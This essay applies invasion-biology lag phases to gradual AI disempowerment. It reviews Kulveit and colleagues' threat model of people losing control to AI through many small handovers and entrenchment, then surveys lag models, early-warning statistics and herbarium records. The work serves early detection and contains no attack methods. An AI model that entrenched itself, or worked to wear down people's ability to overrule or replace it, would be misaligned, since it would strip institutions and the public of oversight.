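# Detecting gradual AI disempowerment early: what lag phases in biological invasions can teach

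## Gradual disempowerment and the idea of a lag phase

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI rather than a sudden takeover. For example, a company might let a model screen job applications, or a ministry might let one draft its replies to the public. Each handover may be sensible when it is made, but the worry is that together they could erode human influence without anybody noticing in time.

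Invasion biology, the study of species that people carry into new regions, offers one way to think about the timing of gradual disempowerment. Some introduced plants and animals stay scarce for decades and then spread fast, so a long quiet period doesn't show that a species is safe. Crooks (2005), in *Lag times and exotic species*, advises managers to assume that any introduced species could do harm, because "long periods of seemingly consistent behaviour can be poor predictors" of what it will do later. It is much less clear whether the same reasoning applies to an institution in which AI's role has changed little for years, and the answer depends on what exactly would be spreading.

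### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the reasons why large institutions serve people as well as they do. Some of the reasons are obvious: people vote, and they choose what to buy. Another is easy to overlook. Firms and governments need human labour and human thought in order to run at all, and that need gives people a hold on them which nobody designed. A government that relies on clerks, taxpayers and soldiers cannot ignore all of them for long. The argument then goes like this:

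1. The economy, culture and the state serve human preferences tolerably well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Deliberate human action keeps them in line, and so does their need for human workers and human judgement.
3. As AI does more of the work and the thinking, that need shrinks, and votes and purchases lose force along with it.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
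5. Lost influence in one area weakens people's position in the others.
6. If the losses build up together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps for good.

None of this requires a power-seeking AI system, but much of the argument depends on the claim that the losses reinforce one another. If they didn't, people could use one kind of influence to restore another. For example, voters whose wages fall could elect a government that taxes the automated firms. In the conference version of the paper, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and that cultural shifts alter economic and political behaviour. People's ability to repair the damage would then weaken as the damage grows.

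Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks even though their lives may keep improving. They become richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces and what the state decides. In absolute disempowerment, people become worse off than before and may struggle to meet basic needs. Relative loss is not always a disaster. European aristocrats lost much of their relative power during the industrial revolution, and many still lived as comfortably as before, although their power passed to other people.

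Relative disempowerment may come first and feel pleasant, which is a problem for anyone hoping for a warning. One figure in the paper shows wages rising and later collapsing, so someone tracking wages would see good news until late in the process. Co-author David Duvenaud described a similar possibility in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Goods and services might get cheaper and things might seem fine for a long time, with the "scary phase" starting only once the machine economy has doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce.

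Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise, resist, and sometimes turn against a technology they had welcomed. It would be historically unusual for a society to slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This seems a good reason to doubt that the process must run to its end, but it is less reassuring for early detection. Jedlička also expects AI's course to branch, reverse or shift abruptly, and an abrupt shift is no easier to foresee when public anger causes it.

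Mutual reinforcement suggests that the decline in human influence would speed up, but Kulveit and colleagues do not say when. They propose metrics of human influence and leave tipping points as a question for research. The idea of a lag phase comes from biology and is an addition to their argument.

### Stages of an invasion, and two kinds of delay

The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, lists four *invasion stages*: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. Introduction is the arrival of a species in a new region, by accident or on purpose. Establishment follows if the arrivals survive, reproduce and form a self-sustaining population. Spread is the growth of that population's range. In *The spread of non‐native species*, Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues (2025) describe the usual simplified curve for spread: a lag with limited expansion,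 then rapid expansion, then a slowdown at saturation, when the species has occupied most of the suitable habitat. They treat the curve as a rough guide. Within Australia alone, for instance, house sparrows advanced anywhere from 6 to over 100 kilometres a year.

The adoption of an AI system loosely parallels these stages. An organization runs a pilot and keeps using the system routinely after the pilot's budget ends. Managers then extend it to more decisions and offices, until few suitable tasks are left for it to take over.

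A lag phase is a period of little or no spread after arrival, followed by a real rise in the rate of spread. Aagaard and Lockwood (2013) found evidence of lags of 8 to 39 years in 15 of the 17 introduced bird species they examined in Hawaii. Lags are less common in some other groups. Robeck, Essl and colleagues identified them in 35% of the plant invasions they assessed (*Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*). Pearson (2024), in *Biological Invasions*, gives several possible explanations for what ends a real lag. Animals at low density may have trouble finding mates until their numbers pass a threshold, which is one form of Allee effect. A newcomer may need time to adapt to its surroundings through natural selection. It may also cross with a native relative and produce a more aggressive hybrid, as happened with cordgrass.

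An apparent lag is a delay that shows up in the records even though the growth rate never changed, because early growth was too small to notice or was poorly recorded. Ten plants that double every year become 320 after five years and 10,240 after ten. A surveyor who overlooks anything under 5,000 plants sees nothing for eight years and an outbreak in the ninth. Pearson thinks that this arithmetic, together with differences in how fast organisms breed, could explain much of the variation in lag times. A change in recording effort (how much people search and report) can also create an apparent lag, and Osunkoya (2021) notes that some ecologists regard lag phases in general as artefacts.

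Apparent and real lags require different methods of detection. In an apparent lag, the small early population is already growing at the rate that will later cause trouble, so a surveyor who counts carefully could project that growth forward. In a real lag, even perfect counts would show a small, nearly steady population until the change, so the surveyor would have to watch whatever is holding the population back.

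Pearson also observes that eradication and control work best before an invader has become widespread. For AI, the condition to avoid is entrenchment, in which an institution can no longer remove or overrule an AI system without disruption or expense that it is unwilling or unable to bear. For example, a hospital board might have the legal right to switch off the software that writes the nurses' rotas, but the people who once wrote rotas by hand have retired, only this software can read the staff records, and going back would mean closing wards for months. The board complains about the software but renews the contract. A richer hospital might still be able to remove the same software, so entrenchment depends on the institution as much as on the system. Entrenchment also need not follow a lag, since a hospital could reach it through steady steps or a single bad procurement decision.

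### Wide use, dependence and lost control

Human control is people's practical ability to understand, overrule and replace AI in a decision, as distinct from formal authority over it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control in nearly the same way, as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to alter the outcome. The paper separates technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor or stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether anyone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Technical control, such as an off switch, gives little protection if nobody is in a position to use it.

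In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) prefer to define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that view, people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI. Two of their points also apply to the narrower definition: control comes in degrees, and a claim about it has to specify who has it and at what level. For example, a ward sister may lose all say over the rota while the hospital board could still, at a price, scrap the software.

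Wide use of AI, dependence on it, and loss of control to it are different things. Suppose a planning office has forty case officers who decide applications for building work, and an AI model drafts every recommendation and letter. An adoption survey would put the office at 100%, but its dependence is moderate and its control is intact. The officers decide one case in ten, chosen by lot, without the model. They reverse about 6% of its recommendations and write down why. When the supplier's service failed for four days, the office carried on at roughly half speed, and later that year the head of the office changed suppliers within a month.

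Now suppose the office halves its staff, and the remaining officers become much more dependent on the model because they can't meet their legal deadlines without it. They may still have control if they can spot a bad recommendation, have the time and standing to reverse it, and could switch to another supplier. They lose control when they forget the planning rules, or when reversing a recommendation takes more time than they have. The adoption figure stays at 100% throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, likewise allows that, on the scale of a civilisation, dependence need not produce disempowerment and formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared.

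### The lag hypothesis

Investigators could measure human control in a set of institutions at regular intervals. They might plant errors in an AI system's output and count how many the staff catch and reverse, or test how well the office runs with the system off. If the lag hypothesis is right, control will fall slowly for a long stretch and then markedly faster, and people with the earlier measurements will not have been able to predict when the change would come.

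Steady compounding can look like a shift to a "faster rate". Suppose staff have lost the ability to overrule the AI in 1% of an office's decisions, and this share grows by 40% a year. It reaches about 5% after five years, 29% after ten and 79% after thirteen. The later losses would surprise many people, but the growth rate is constant, so anyone who measured the early losses well could have forecast them. This is an apparent lag, because the hypothesis requires the growth rate itself to rise.

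The hypothesis could be wrong in several ways. Control might hold steady, or recover after a scandal. It might decline at a constant pace, or the loss might compound at a constant rate. The decline might also speed up as predicted, but at a date that could be predicted from the early measurements. Investigators would have to define "markedly" before looking at the data; a doubling of the rate that lasts for several measurements seems reasonable. The claim about foresight is the hardest to test fairly, since people can nearly always find a warning sign afterwards. Forecasters would need to record their predictions in advance, and the study would have to include institutions where nothing went wrong.

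No published study appears to have directly tested whether gradual disempowerment has a lag phase. The closest, *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), models people's skill at a task together with the share of the task they delegate to AI. Skill grows with practice and fades with delegation. Delegation grows when AI outperforms people and when others delegate too. In the simulations, average skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, settles above 0.8 when AI's capability is below 80% of expert level, but at about 0.16 when capability is 90%. This is a sharp drop between levels of AI capability, not over time, because the model holds capability fixed in each run. It would produce a lag over time only if capability rose past the threshold while people were using the system.

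Park and colleagues then fitted their skill equation to mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international school test, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation to AI. With three parameters, the equation accounts for about 95% of the variation. But the OECD average fell from 500 to 472 over those years without a sudden collapse, so the good fit cannot show that the threshold exists. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that still needs long-term studies. Control in an institution also depends on authority, staffing and contracts, which pupils' test scores don't measure.

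Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, come closer to claiming that the change is hard to see. In their model, people delegate more whenever AI-assisted work turns out better than their own, and they lose skill from lack of practice. The model has two stable end points, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation, and small differences at the start can determine which one people reach. On the way to losing all skill, people can perform better than they would have without AI before they perform worse. Better AI prolongs this temporary gain and makes more starting points lead to the loss of skill. A manager who looked only at output would see improvement while skill declined. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as an illustration of possible dynamics and don't claim that it matches human behaviour in detail.

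Measurements over time do exist for individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, reports that signs of users adopting distorted beliefs rose markedly from June 2025 in conversations that users had rated. However, the study measures single conversations, and a change in which users leave ratings could produce the same rise, much as a change in recording effort can make plant records increase.

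Others have borrowed from invasion biology or raised concerns about detection without combining the two. *Destructive Creation of New Invasive Technologies* (2025) treats the transformer, the design behind current language models, as an invader, and finds that its patents grew at an exponential rate of about 46% between 2020 and 2024, more than double the rate for two older designs. Patent counts measure inventors' activity, but not whether a planning officer can still overrule a recommendation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might lose control too subtly for anyone to notice before they have ceded authority. It suggests that longitudinal studies, which measure the same thing repeatedly over years, might detect the decline before the worst effects arrive, once researchers define more clearly what they are looking for.

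## Models of how slow spread turns fast

An apparent lag can last for decades. If the ten plants in the earlier example doubled every two years instead of every year, they would take twenty years to pass 10,000, when a botanist might first notice them. Anyone who wants to explain a lag first has to rule out this kind of steady growth.

### Steady growth and a detection threshold

The equation for steady exponential growth is N(t) = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting number, r is the growth rate per head and t is time. For plants that double every two years, r is about 0.35 per year. The population reaches a detection threshold T after ln(T/N₀)/r years. Because this time depends on the logarithm of T, surveyors must lower the threshold a lot to detect the species much earlier. If they notice it at 5,000 plants instead of 10,000, they gain only two years. To gain ten years, they would have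 to notice it at about 310 plants, a population 32 times smaller.

Spread across land can create the same impression of explosive growth. In the simplest models, the edge of the range advances at a constant speed, so the occupied area grows with the square of time. A plant that spreads from a single point at one kilometre a year in every direction adds about 3 square kilometres to its range in its first year and 123 in its twentieth.

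Ecologists disagree about whether the delay produced by steady growth and dispersal counts as a lag. Crooks and Soulé called it an "inherent lag" in a 1999 book chapter, which Hawks summarises in *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?* They used "prolonged lag" for longer delays. Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens reject the idea of an inherent lag in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*. They argue that the rate of spread is the product of dispersal and population growth, so a switch from slow to fast spread must involve a change in at least one of them, and an exponential curve involves no such change.

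Everyone in this dispute agrees on the mathematics. Crooks and Soulé have a practical point, since a few harmless plants can mislead a manager whether the population is growing steadily or going through a real lag. But Hyndman and colleagues' definition is more useful for early warning, because it separates lags caused by how we count from those caused by biology. An inherent lag is an apparent lag in the sense used earlier. On a logarithmic graph, steady growth is a straight line, while a real lag has a bend in it.

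Finding the bend takes several population counts from the early years, and such counts are scarce. In *Population growth lags in introduced species*, Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2021) looked for prolonged lags in 36 introduced populations of ungulates (hoofed mammals such as deer and wild sheep). They used each species' lifespan, age at maturity and number of offspring to calculate how fast the founding herd could have grown, then compared this with its actual growth. Seventeen populations, or 47%, grew significantly more slowly than calculated. They tested rainfall, length of the dry season, gestation period, predators, competitors and hunting, but none of these explained which herds lagged or by how much.

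However, 28 of the studies they used gave only two numbers, the founding population and one later count. In Australia, for example, four chital deer became 44,000 in 130 years, an average of one doubling about every ten years. Two numbers cannot show whether the herd stayed tiny for eighty years and then grew quickly, or grew at the same modest rate throughout. A herd that grew steadily at half its theoretical maximum rate could count as lagging under this method. The 47% is therefore good evidence that many introduced herds grow more slowly than they could, but weaker evidence that their growth later sped up.

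### What can make the rate change

A formula in the review by Haubrock and colleagues helps to sort the possible causes of a real lag. The number of individuals at a place x next year is

n(x, t+1) = ∫ f(n(y, t)) k(y, x) dy

Here f is the number of new recruits that the population at place y produces, and k is the chance that a recruit from y ends up at x. The integral adds up the contributions from every place y. Spread speeds up only if recruitment or dispersal changes. Several mechanisms could change them, though Hyndman and colleagues note that direct evidence tying a particular lag to a particular mechanism is rare. The comparison with AI holds only if institutions have counterparts to at least some of these mechanisms.

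**The Allee effect.** Trouble finding mates is only one form of this effect, which covers any case where individuals survive or breed less well in a sparse population. Flowers may receive too little pollen, for example. A common equation for a strong Allee effect is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1)

N is the number of individuals, and dN/dt is how fast that number changes. K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the habitat can support. A is the Allee threshold, and r sets the overall pace. When N is below A, the last bracket is negative and the population shrinks. Between A and K, both brackets are positive and the population grows. Above K, it shrinks back towards K.

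With r = 0.2 per year, A = 100 and K = 1,000, a population of 50 shrinks at about 10% a year, one of 110 grows at about 2%, and one of 200 grows at 16%. A population that starts at 101 needs about 22 years to reach 200 and only five more to reach 900. This is a real lag, because growth per head rises along the way.

But in this equation any population below A dies out, so a strong Allee effect can't, by itself, explain a species that stays scarce for fifty years and then spreads. Either the population started just above A, or something else, such as a good season or a batch of newcomers, raised it past that threshold. Under a weak Allee effect, sparse populations grow slowly but do not shrink. Taylor, Davis and colleagues found in two different models that a weak effect can slow the spread of an invasive cordgrass (*Consequences of an Allee Effect in the Invasion of a Pacific Estuary*, 2004).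 A quiet period may also happen more than once. The gypsy moth's American range has expanded in regular pulses with pauses in between (Johnson, Liebhold and colleagues, *Allee effects and pulsed invasion by the gypsy moth*).

Before the change, an observer would see poor breeding, such as unmated females or flowers that set no seed. Small clumps would shrink while larger ones grew. Observers can compare clumps across many places at once, without waiting for any one population to start growing quickly. Lags of this kind may also help managers. Latombe, Essl and McGeoch (2020), in *The effect of cross-boundary management on the trajectory to commonness*, simulated a species moving among 20 patches of habitat and found that lags in population growth can make controls between patches more effective. Presumably this is because the individuals that get through are often too few to establish a population.

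**Chance arrival in better habitat.** A species may survive in a poor site until a few individuals happen to reach a good one. Kelly and colleagues cite croton weed, which spread through southern China after a lag of about 20 years. It advanced 20 kilometres a year in favourable regions and 3.7 to 9.8 in less favourable ones. *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* reports that plants often occupy a different climate after the lag, which also fits this explanation.

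Counts of the original population are almost no help in predicting when a seed will happen to reach good ground, because the population stays small and steady until one does. Suppose the chance is 5% each year. The average wait is 20 years, but 40% of such populations will reach good ground within ten years and 36% will still not have reached it after twenty. Those will take another 20 years on average. A map of suitable habitat that the species has not yet reached would at least show where fast spread could begin.

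**A changed environment or a new partner.** *The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations* (Spear, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *sleeper population* for an established population that stays small and causes little harm until a change in its surroundings makes it grow. Without that change, it could stay small indefinitely.

Their main example comes from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where ecologists had sampled the small drifting animals every two weeks in the ice-free season since 1976. In July 2009 a predatory crustacean called the spiny water flea appeared, and by the autumn there were 300 per cubic metre. *Outbreak of an undetected invasive species triggered by a climate anomaly* (Walsh, Munoz and Vander Zanden, 2016) reports that a search for earlier traces found two individuals in stored samples from before 2009, and tail spines in lake mud from about 1994, give or take five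 years. The species had gone unnoticed through as many as 200 rounds of sampling.

Walsh and colleagues built a population model in which the water fleas' development, breeding and deaths depended on temperature. In the model, the species persisted at low numbers through the lake's usual hot summers. It broke out in 2009, which had the coolest July since at least 1895. The water fleas produced so many resting eggs that year that their numbers stayed high after the warm summers returned. So a temporary change can have a lasting effect, and waiting for the trigger to pass may not end the outbreak.

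Other triggers are slower or easier to see:

- On the German island of Sylt, common cordgrass stayed scarce for about 15 years. Spear and colleagues cite the suggestion that it took off when warming pushed spring water temperatures past 4°C, which its seeds need to germinate, and 7°C, which it needs for photosynthesis.
- Cats lived on Macquarie Island for 60 years with fairly little effect on its native birds. Then people introduced rabbits, which fed a larger cat population, and two bird species disappeared from the island.
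- Fennel stayed scarce on Santa Cruz Island in California for over a century while livestock grazed there. It spread after managers removed the livestock, presumably in the hope of helping native plants.
- Three species of introduced fig tree in Florida could not reproduce without the wasps that pollinate them. The wasps arrived decades later, and the figs began to spread.

The warning signs an observer could see depend on the trigger. Healthy adult fig trees with no seedlings were a clear sign that something was missing. Someone who knew the cordgrass's temperature limits could have watched the water temperature approach them. In Lake Mendota, however, there were no water fleas in the regular samples until the outbreak.

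**Evolution after arrival.** Adaptation can take a long time to end a lag, because natural selection works poorly in small populations. According to Hawks, Crooks and Soulé thought that populations of fewer than about 50 were unlikely to evolve improvements, and that chance would largely outweigh selection until a population reached about a thousand. A growing population produces more useful variation, which helps it grow further, and this feedback could make the eventual take-off steeper.

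Counting plants would miss the early part of the process. Suppose 1,000 plants just replace themselves each year, and one more plant has genes that let its line double annually. After five years the new line has 32 plants, and the total has risen by only 3%. After ten years it has 1,024, and the total has doubled. After thirteen it has 8,192. An observer counting plants would see almost no change for the first five years, but one sampling their genes could find the new line growing steadily from early on, with no real delay.

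When Crooks and Soulé wrote their chapter, they knew of essentially no invasion in which researchers had shown that such adaptation mattered. Researchers have since documented many cases of evolution during invasions. Hawks adds that it was not clear whether the lags would have ended without those changes.

**Repeated introductions.** Propagule pressure, meaning the number of individuals introduced and the number of separate introductions, can end a lag in several ways. New arrivals can lift a population over an Allee threshold. They can also bring new genes, as happened with a Cuban lizard in Florida whose founders came from several sources. People may also carry the species past barriers it would not have crossed alone. *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations* finds that growth in horticulture makes lags shorter and less variable, as theory predicts. But those lags run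 from a plant's introduction to its establishment in the wild, so they come before the stage discussed here.

An observer would see sudden additions to the population, and trade records might show that more were coming. But new arrivals are easy to confuse with survivors. When fruit flies, including the medfly, kept turning up in small areas of California, officials assumed that each outbreak came from a new introduction and concentrated on restricting shipping. According to Spear and colleagues, closer study of where and when the flies appeared pointed to populations that had been living in California all along, which shipping restrictions could do little about.

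### A simulated lag with a known cause

The medfly mistake casts doubt on other explanations of why a lag ended. Most come from people looking back at an invasion, and almost any decade includes an event they could blame, such as a warm summer, a flood or a new road. In *Invasion lags*, Coutts, Helmstedt and Bennett (2018) tested this kind of reasoning on an invasion whose cause they controlled.

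One study simulated a population spreading over a fragmented landscape, where suitable habitat lies in separate pieces, and introduced a sudden, discrete change in dispersal to end the lag. It found that the ability to predict lags was "minimal even under controlled circumstances". This should have been an easy case, because the change had one cause and happened at one moment, and the data had no gaps or errors from lost records or careless collecting.

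They also found a real risk of blaming the wrong mechanism when people rely on the course of an invasion and on coincidences in timing. This could happen in a fragmented landscape. A few seeds might cross a gap by chance and speed up the invasion before dispersal changes. Or dispersal might improve, but the population still has to wait years for a seed to land in the next good patch. Either way, the visible acceleration and its cause happen at different times, and something irrelevant may match the timing better.

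In Lake Mendota, the long delay before the water flea outbreak is better established than its cause. Spines in the mud show that the water flea was there long before 2009. The evidence that a cold summer triggered the outbreak goes beyond coincidental timing, because Walsh and colleagues supported it with a temperature model. But they based much of that model on measurements from the years after the outbreak, and they had only one outbreak and one exceptional July to explain.

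Coutts and colleagues conclude that precaution is the only sound approach for most alien species. *Microbiome transfer from native to invasive species may increase invasion risk* (2024) states that lags are "currently not predictable" and that harmless species and future invaders therefore look alike. The simulation supports this pessimism for anyone who has only the history of an invasion, but it is weaker evidence against measuring a cause directly. A surveyor who tracked how far seeds travel each year might notice a change in dispersal when it happened, even if nobody could have predicted it. That would leave some time to act if the population took a while to respond.

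### Critical slowing down

Counts alone might warn that slow spread is about to turn fast, whatever the cause. Near some tipping points, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called *critical slowing down*. The variance of a series of measurements should then rise, because new shocks arrive before the effects of old ones have faded. The autocorrelation (the correlation between successive measurements) should also rise, because each measurement is more like the one before it.

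The Allee equation can show how this works if newcomers keep arriving in a population below the threshold. With the same values as before, one newcomer a year sustains a population of about 5, and four a year sustain about 29. Above roughly 4.75 a year, the population no longer settles at a low level and eventually climbs towards its carrying capacity.

Recovery slows well before that point. At one arrival a year, a small disturbance takes about 6 years to fade by two-thirds. At four a year it takes about 13 years, and at 4.7 about 49 years. If the yearly shocks stay the same size, the variance more than doubles as arrivals rise from one to four a year, and the correlation between one year's count and the next rises from about 0.84 to 0.93.

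This depends on a gradual approach to the tipping point, which only some causes of a lag involve.

| What ends the quiet period | Slower recovery beforehand? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth passing a detection threshold | No | The growth rate never changes, and the population has no steady level to return to |
| A rising trickle of newcomers, with an Allee effect | Yes | The low steady level becomes less stable before it disappears |
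| Slow warming towards a temperature limit | Sometimes | Losses shrink gradually, but newcomers must sustain the population in the meantime |
| Chance arrival in better habitat | No | The original population is as stable as ever |
| One unusual season, a large shipment or a new partner species | No | The change comes as a jump |
| Evolution of a better-adapted type | Usually not | The new type grows from its first appearance while the total barely moves |

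Even where the signal exists, an observer could easily miss it. Suppose that ecologists count a population perfectly every year, for 30 years while one newcomer arrives annually and for another 30 while four do. They sound the alarm if autocorrelation has risen by more than chance would produce one time in twenty. A rough calculation suggests that they would catch the change less than one time in five. Detecting it reliably would take about 230 years of counts at each arrival rate. Counting every week would hardly help, because a slow recovery takes a long time to measure. A species with a much faster life cycle would need a shorter record, but it might also reach its tipping point sooner.

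Real counts from a lag phase are worse than this. Regular sampling of Lake Mendota found no water fleas before 2009, so the counts had no variance to track.

False alarms are also easy to produce. If more erratic weather doubles the size of the yearly shocks, the variance quadruples even though the population recovers as fast as before. Better counting can also cause a false alarm. If the true autocorrelation is 0.8 but counting errors make up half of the variance in the records, the measured autocorrelation will be only 0.4. As surveyors improve their methods, it will climb towards 0.8, and the population will seem to be approaching a tipping point even though only the counting has changed.

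Requiring variance and autocorrelation to rise together would remove these two false alarms, since erratic weather raises only the variance and better counting lowers it. It would not remove every false alarm, because a shift towards longer runs of wet or dry years can raise both even when no tipping point is near.

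## Collection records and the length of lag phases

Hardly anyone counts an introduced plant while it is rare, so ecologists usually have to reconstruct the start of an invasion from herbaria. A herbarium is a collection of dried plants, each labelled with the date, place and collector. If botanists collected a weed twice near one harbour in the 1890s and forty times across the country in the 1960s, it presumably spread in between. With enough specimens, an ecologist can look for the year when the spread accelerated, which would mark the end of a lag.

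Estimates of how many invaders go through a lag phase depend heavily on the statistical method. For one set of New Zealand weeds, ecologists have found lags in as few as 12% of cases and as many as 95%. This matters for early warning because a quiet start is almost no evidence that a newcomer is safe if nearly every invader has one, though it is more reassuring if few do.

### What a dated specimen can show

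The date on a specimen is only the latest possible date of arrival, which may have been much earlier. Botanists collected the first Australian specimen of the American sea rocket, a beach plant, on Phillip Island in 1863. Cousens, Ades and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessment of the invasion history of two species of Cakile*, quote the collector's note that people had known it there "wild since 20 years". Hyndman and colleagues report that South African farmers knew the grass serrated tussock before 1930, although the first specimen there dates from 1952. Animal records have the same problem. *Rewriting the history of the invasive spiny water flea in North America* presents evidence that this species arrived at least a century earlier than most people believed.

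A late first specimen makes a lag look shorter than it was, but sparse early collecting can make a lag appear where there was none. Suppose a plant is equally common in 1880 and 1980, but ten times as many botanists are working in 1980. They will collect about ten times as many specimens, and the plant will seem to have spread. Collecting policies also changed. Hyndman and colleagues note that some herbaria did not welcome weeds in certain periods and made a special effort to collect them in others.

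People also search harder for a species once it worries them. *Multiple introductions and population structure during the rapid expansion* uses 2,915 records to trace the spread of Sahara mustard through the American Southwest and finds no lag. But the plant's recorded range changed most as land managers identified it as a concern, especially after 2000, and some of that change may reflect the managers' attention. A register of AI failures would have the same weakness, since reports could multiply after a scandal because more people were looking.

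Some specimens are also mislabelled. When Cousens and colleagues checked the sea rockets in Australia's main herbaria, they corrected a small number in most collections, usually European plants labelled as the American species. The European species was replacing the American one along much of the coast, so these mistakes would have made it look rarer than it was.

### Lags in nearly every species

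Aikio, Duncan and Hulme (2010), in *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions*, set out to separate real lags from the effects of uneven collecting. They studied 105 weeds in New Zealand. For each year, they divided the number of specimens of a weed by the number of specimens of all alien plants, which partly corrects for changes in how much botanists collected. They then calculated a running total of these proportions.

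If a plant's abundance doesn't change and botanists keep searching at the same rate, the running total of records should rise in a straight line. Aikio and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line for the lag and a second line or a curve for the increase that followed. When this two-part model fitted better than a one-part model, they concluded that there had been a lag, ending where the two parts met. Nearly all the weeds had a lag. It averaged around 20 to 30 years, and only 4% of the weeds had one longer than 40 years.

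In *Lengths and correlates of lag phases in upper-Midwest plant invasions*, Larkin (2011) applied the method to northern Wisconsin, southern Wisconsin and the area around southern Lake Michigan. Larkin treated each species in each region as a separate series, which gave 257 series with at least 15 yearly records. Larkin found lags in 197 of them (77%), lasting from 3 to 140 years with a mean of 47.

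Larkin regarded these lengths as minimums, because the method misses the "lag before the lag", the time between a plant's arrival and its first collection. Siberian elm in northern Wisconsin, for example, had a measured lag of only seven years, which is implausibly short for a long-lived tree.

Both studies chose plants that people already considered weeds, invaders or potential invaders. A plant that arrived in 1880 and has grown harmlessly in one place ever since had little chance of being included. So even if the 77% were correct, it would apply only to plants that had already attracted concern, and would not give the chance that an introduced plant that has not yet spread will do so later.

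Larkin also found that early arrivals seemed to have much longer lags, with a mean of 67 years for plants first recorded before 1899 and 16 for those first recorded after 1953. This is an artefact, because a plant that arrived in 1960 cannot have finished a 100-year lag by 2008. When Larkin reran the analysis using only the first 50 years of data for each plant, the relationship disappeared. However, 43% of the series that had shown a lag no longer did, because they no longer fitted a two-part model. Even after half a century, an observer would often have had no sign that a plant's spread would speed up. Records of how institutions use large language models cover only a few years, so they could not yet reveal a lag of similar length.

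### Why running totals exaggerate lags

Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed both sets of data in 2015. Their main objection was to the running totals.

Suppose botanists collect a plant at a constant average rate of one specimen a year and, by chance, find 14 in the first twenty years and 26 in the next twenty. A split at least this uneven happens about 8% of the time when the rate is constant, so it is weak evidence of a lag. It looks convincing on a graph of running totals, however, because the points climb smoothly in both periods and almost twice as steeply in the second.

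An ordinary regression will usually support it too, because the method treats the forty totals as independent. But each total contains all the earlier ones, so one lucky find in 1905 raises every later point on the graph. The totals also become more variable as they grow, while the regression assumes constant variability. Both errors make the results look more certain than they are. Economists call this problem *spurious regression*.

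Gaps in collecting are even more misleading. If a botanist picks one specimen in 1870 and nobody picks another until 1930, the running total stays at one for sixty years. In a regression, those sixty flat points look like ideal evidence for a lag, but collectors may just not have visited the places where the plant was growing. Using their own method, Hyndman and colleagues rejected very long lags that Aikio and colleagues had reported. They found that the record in every rejected case began with a single specimen, followed by decades without another.

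They also doubted the fitted curves. In more than two thirds of Aikio and colleagues' cases, the best fit for the period of increase was the von Bertalanffy curve, which is steepest at its start and then levels off. Applied to specimens, it implies that botanists suddenly start collecting the plant much faster when the lag ends, then gradually slow down until they stop. But a population that has just begun to grow is still small, so the collecting rate should change very little at first.

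Aikio and colleagues confirmed that their method was accurate on simulated data. This supports the method only if the simulated collecting resembles what botanists actually did.

### A model of yearly counts

The alternative that Hyndman and colleagues proposed uses the number of specimens in each year, without adding them up:

n(t) ~ Poisson(N(t) · exp f(t))

- **n(t)** is the number of specimens of the plant that botanists collected in year t.
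- **N(t)** is the number of specimens of all alien plants that they collected in that year. It stands in for recording effort.
- **exp f(t)** is the plant's expected share of those specimens. Using the exponential keeps the share above zero. If f(t) is −6.9, for example, the share is about one in a thousand.
- **Poisson** is a standard distribution for counts of separate events. It gives the probability of finding 0, 1, 2 or more specimens when the average is N(t) · exp f(t).

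The Poisson part gives less influence to years with few specimens. Suppose one in a thousand alien specimens is of this plant. In a year when botanists collect 2,000 alien specimens, they should find two of this plant on average, and the chance of finding none is 14%. If they collect only 200, that chance is 82%. So when botanists collect few specimens, finding none of this plant is much weaker evidence that it is rare. Dividing n(t) by N(t), as Aikio and colleagues did, loses this information, because one specimen out of ten then counts as much as a 10% share based on thousands.

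The lag appears in the shape of f(t), which the model keeps flat until some year and then lets change in a series of straight segments. If f(t) rises by 0.1 a year, for instance, the plant's share grows by about 10.5% a year and doubles roughly every seven years. Hyndman and colleagues chose the number and position of the joints between segments with a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. They counted a plant as having a lag if the best-scoring model had at least one joint and f(t) rose after the first.

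The researchers could not tell whether a year without specimens was a real zero or missing data, so they ran every analysis twice, once under each assumption.

| Data | Running totals | Yearly counts, empty years as zeros | Yearly counts, empty years as missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 191 series | At least 95%; mean lag 20–30 years | 28%; mean 25 years | 12%; mean 39 years |
| Upper Midwest, 257 series | 77%; mean 47 years | 40%; mean 33 years | 25%; mean 37 years |

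The dispute is mainly over how many plants have a lag. Estimates of its length changed much less, and a detectable lag seems to last a few decades on average under any of these methods.

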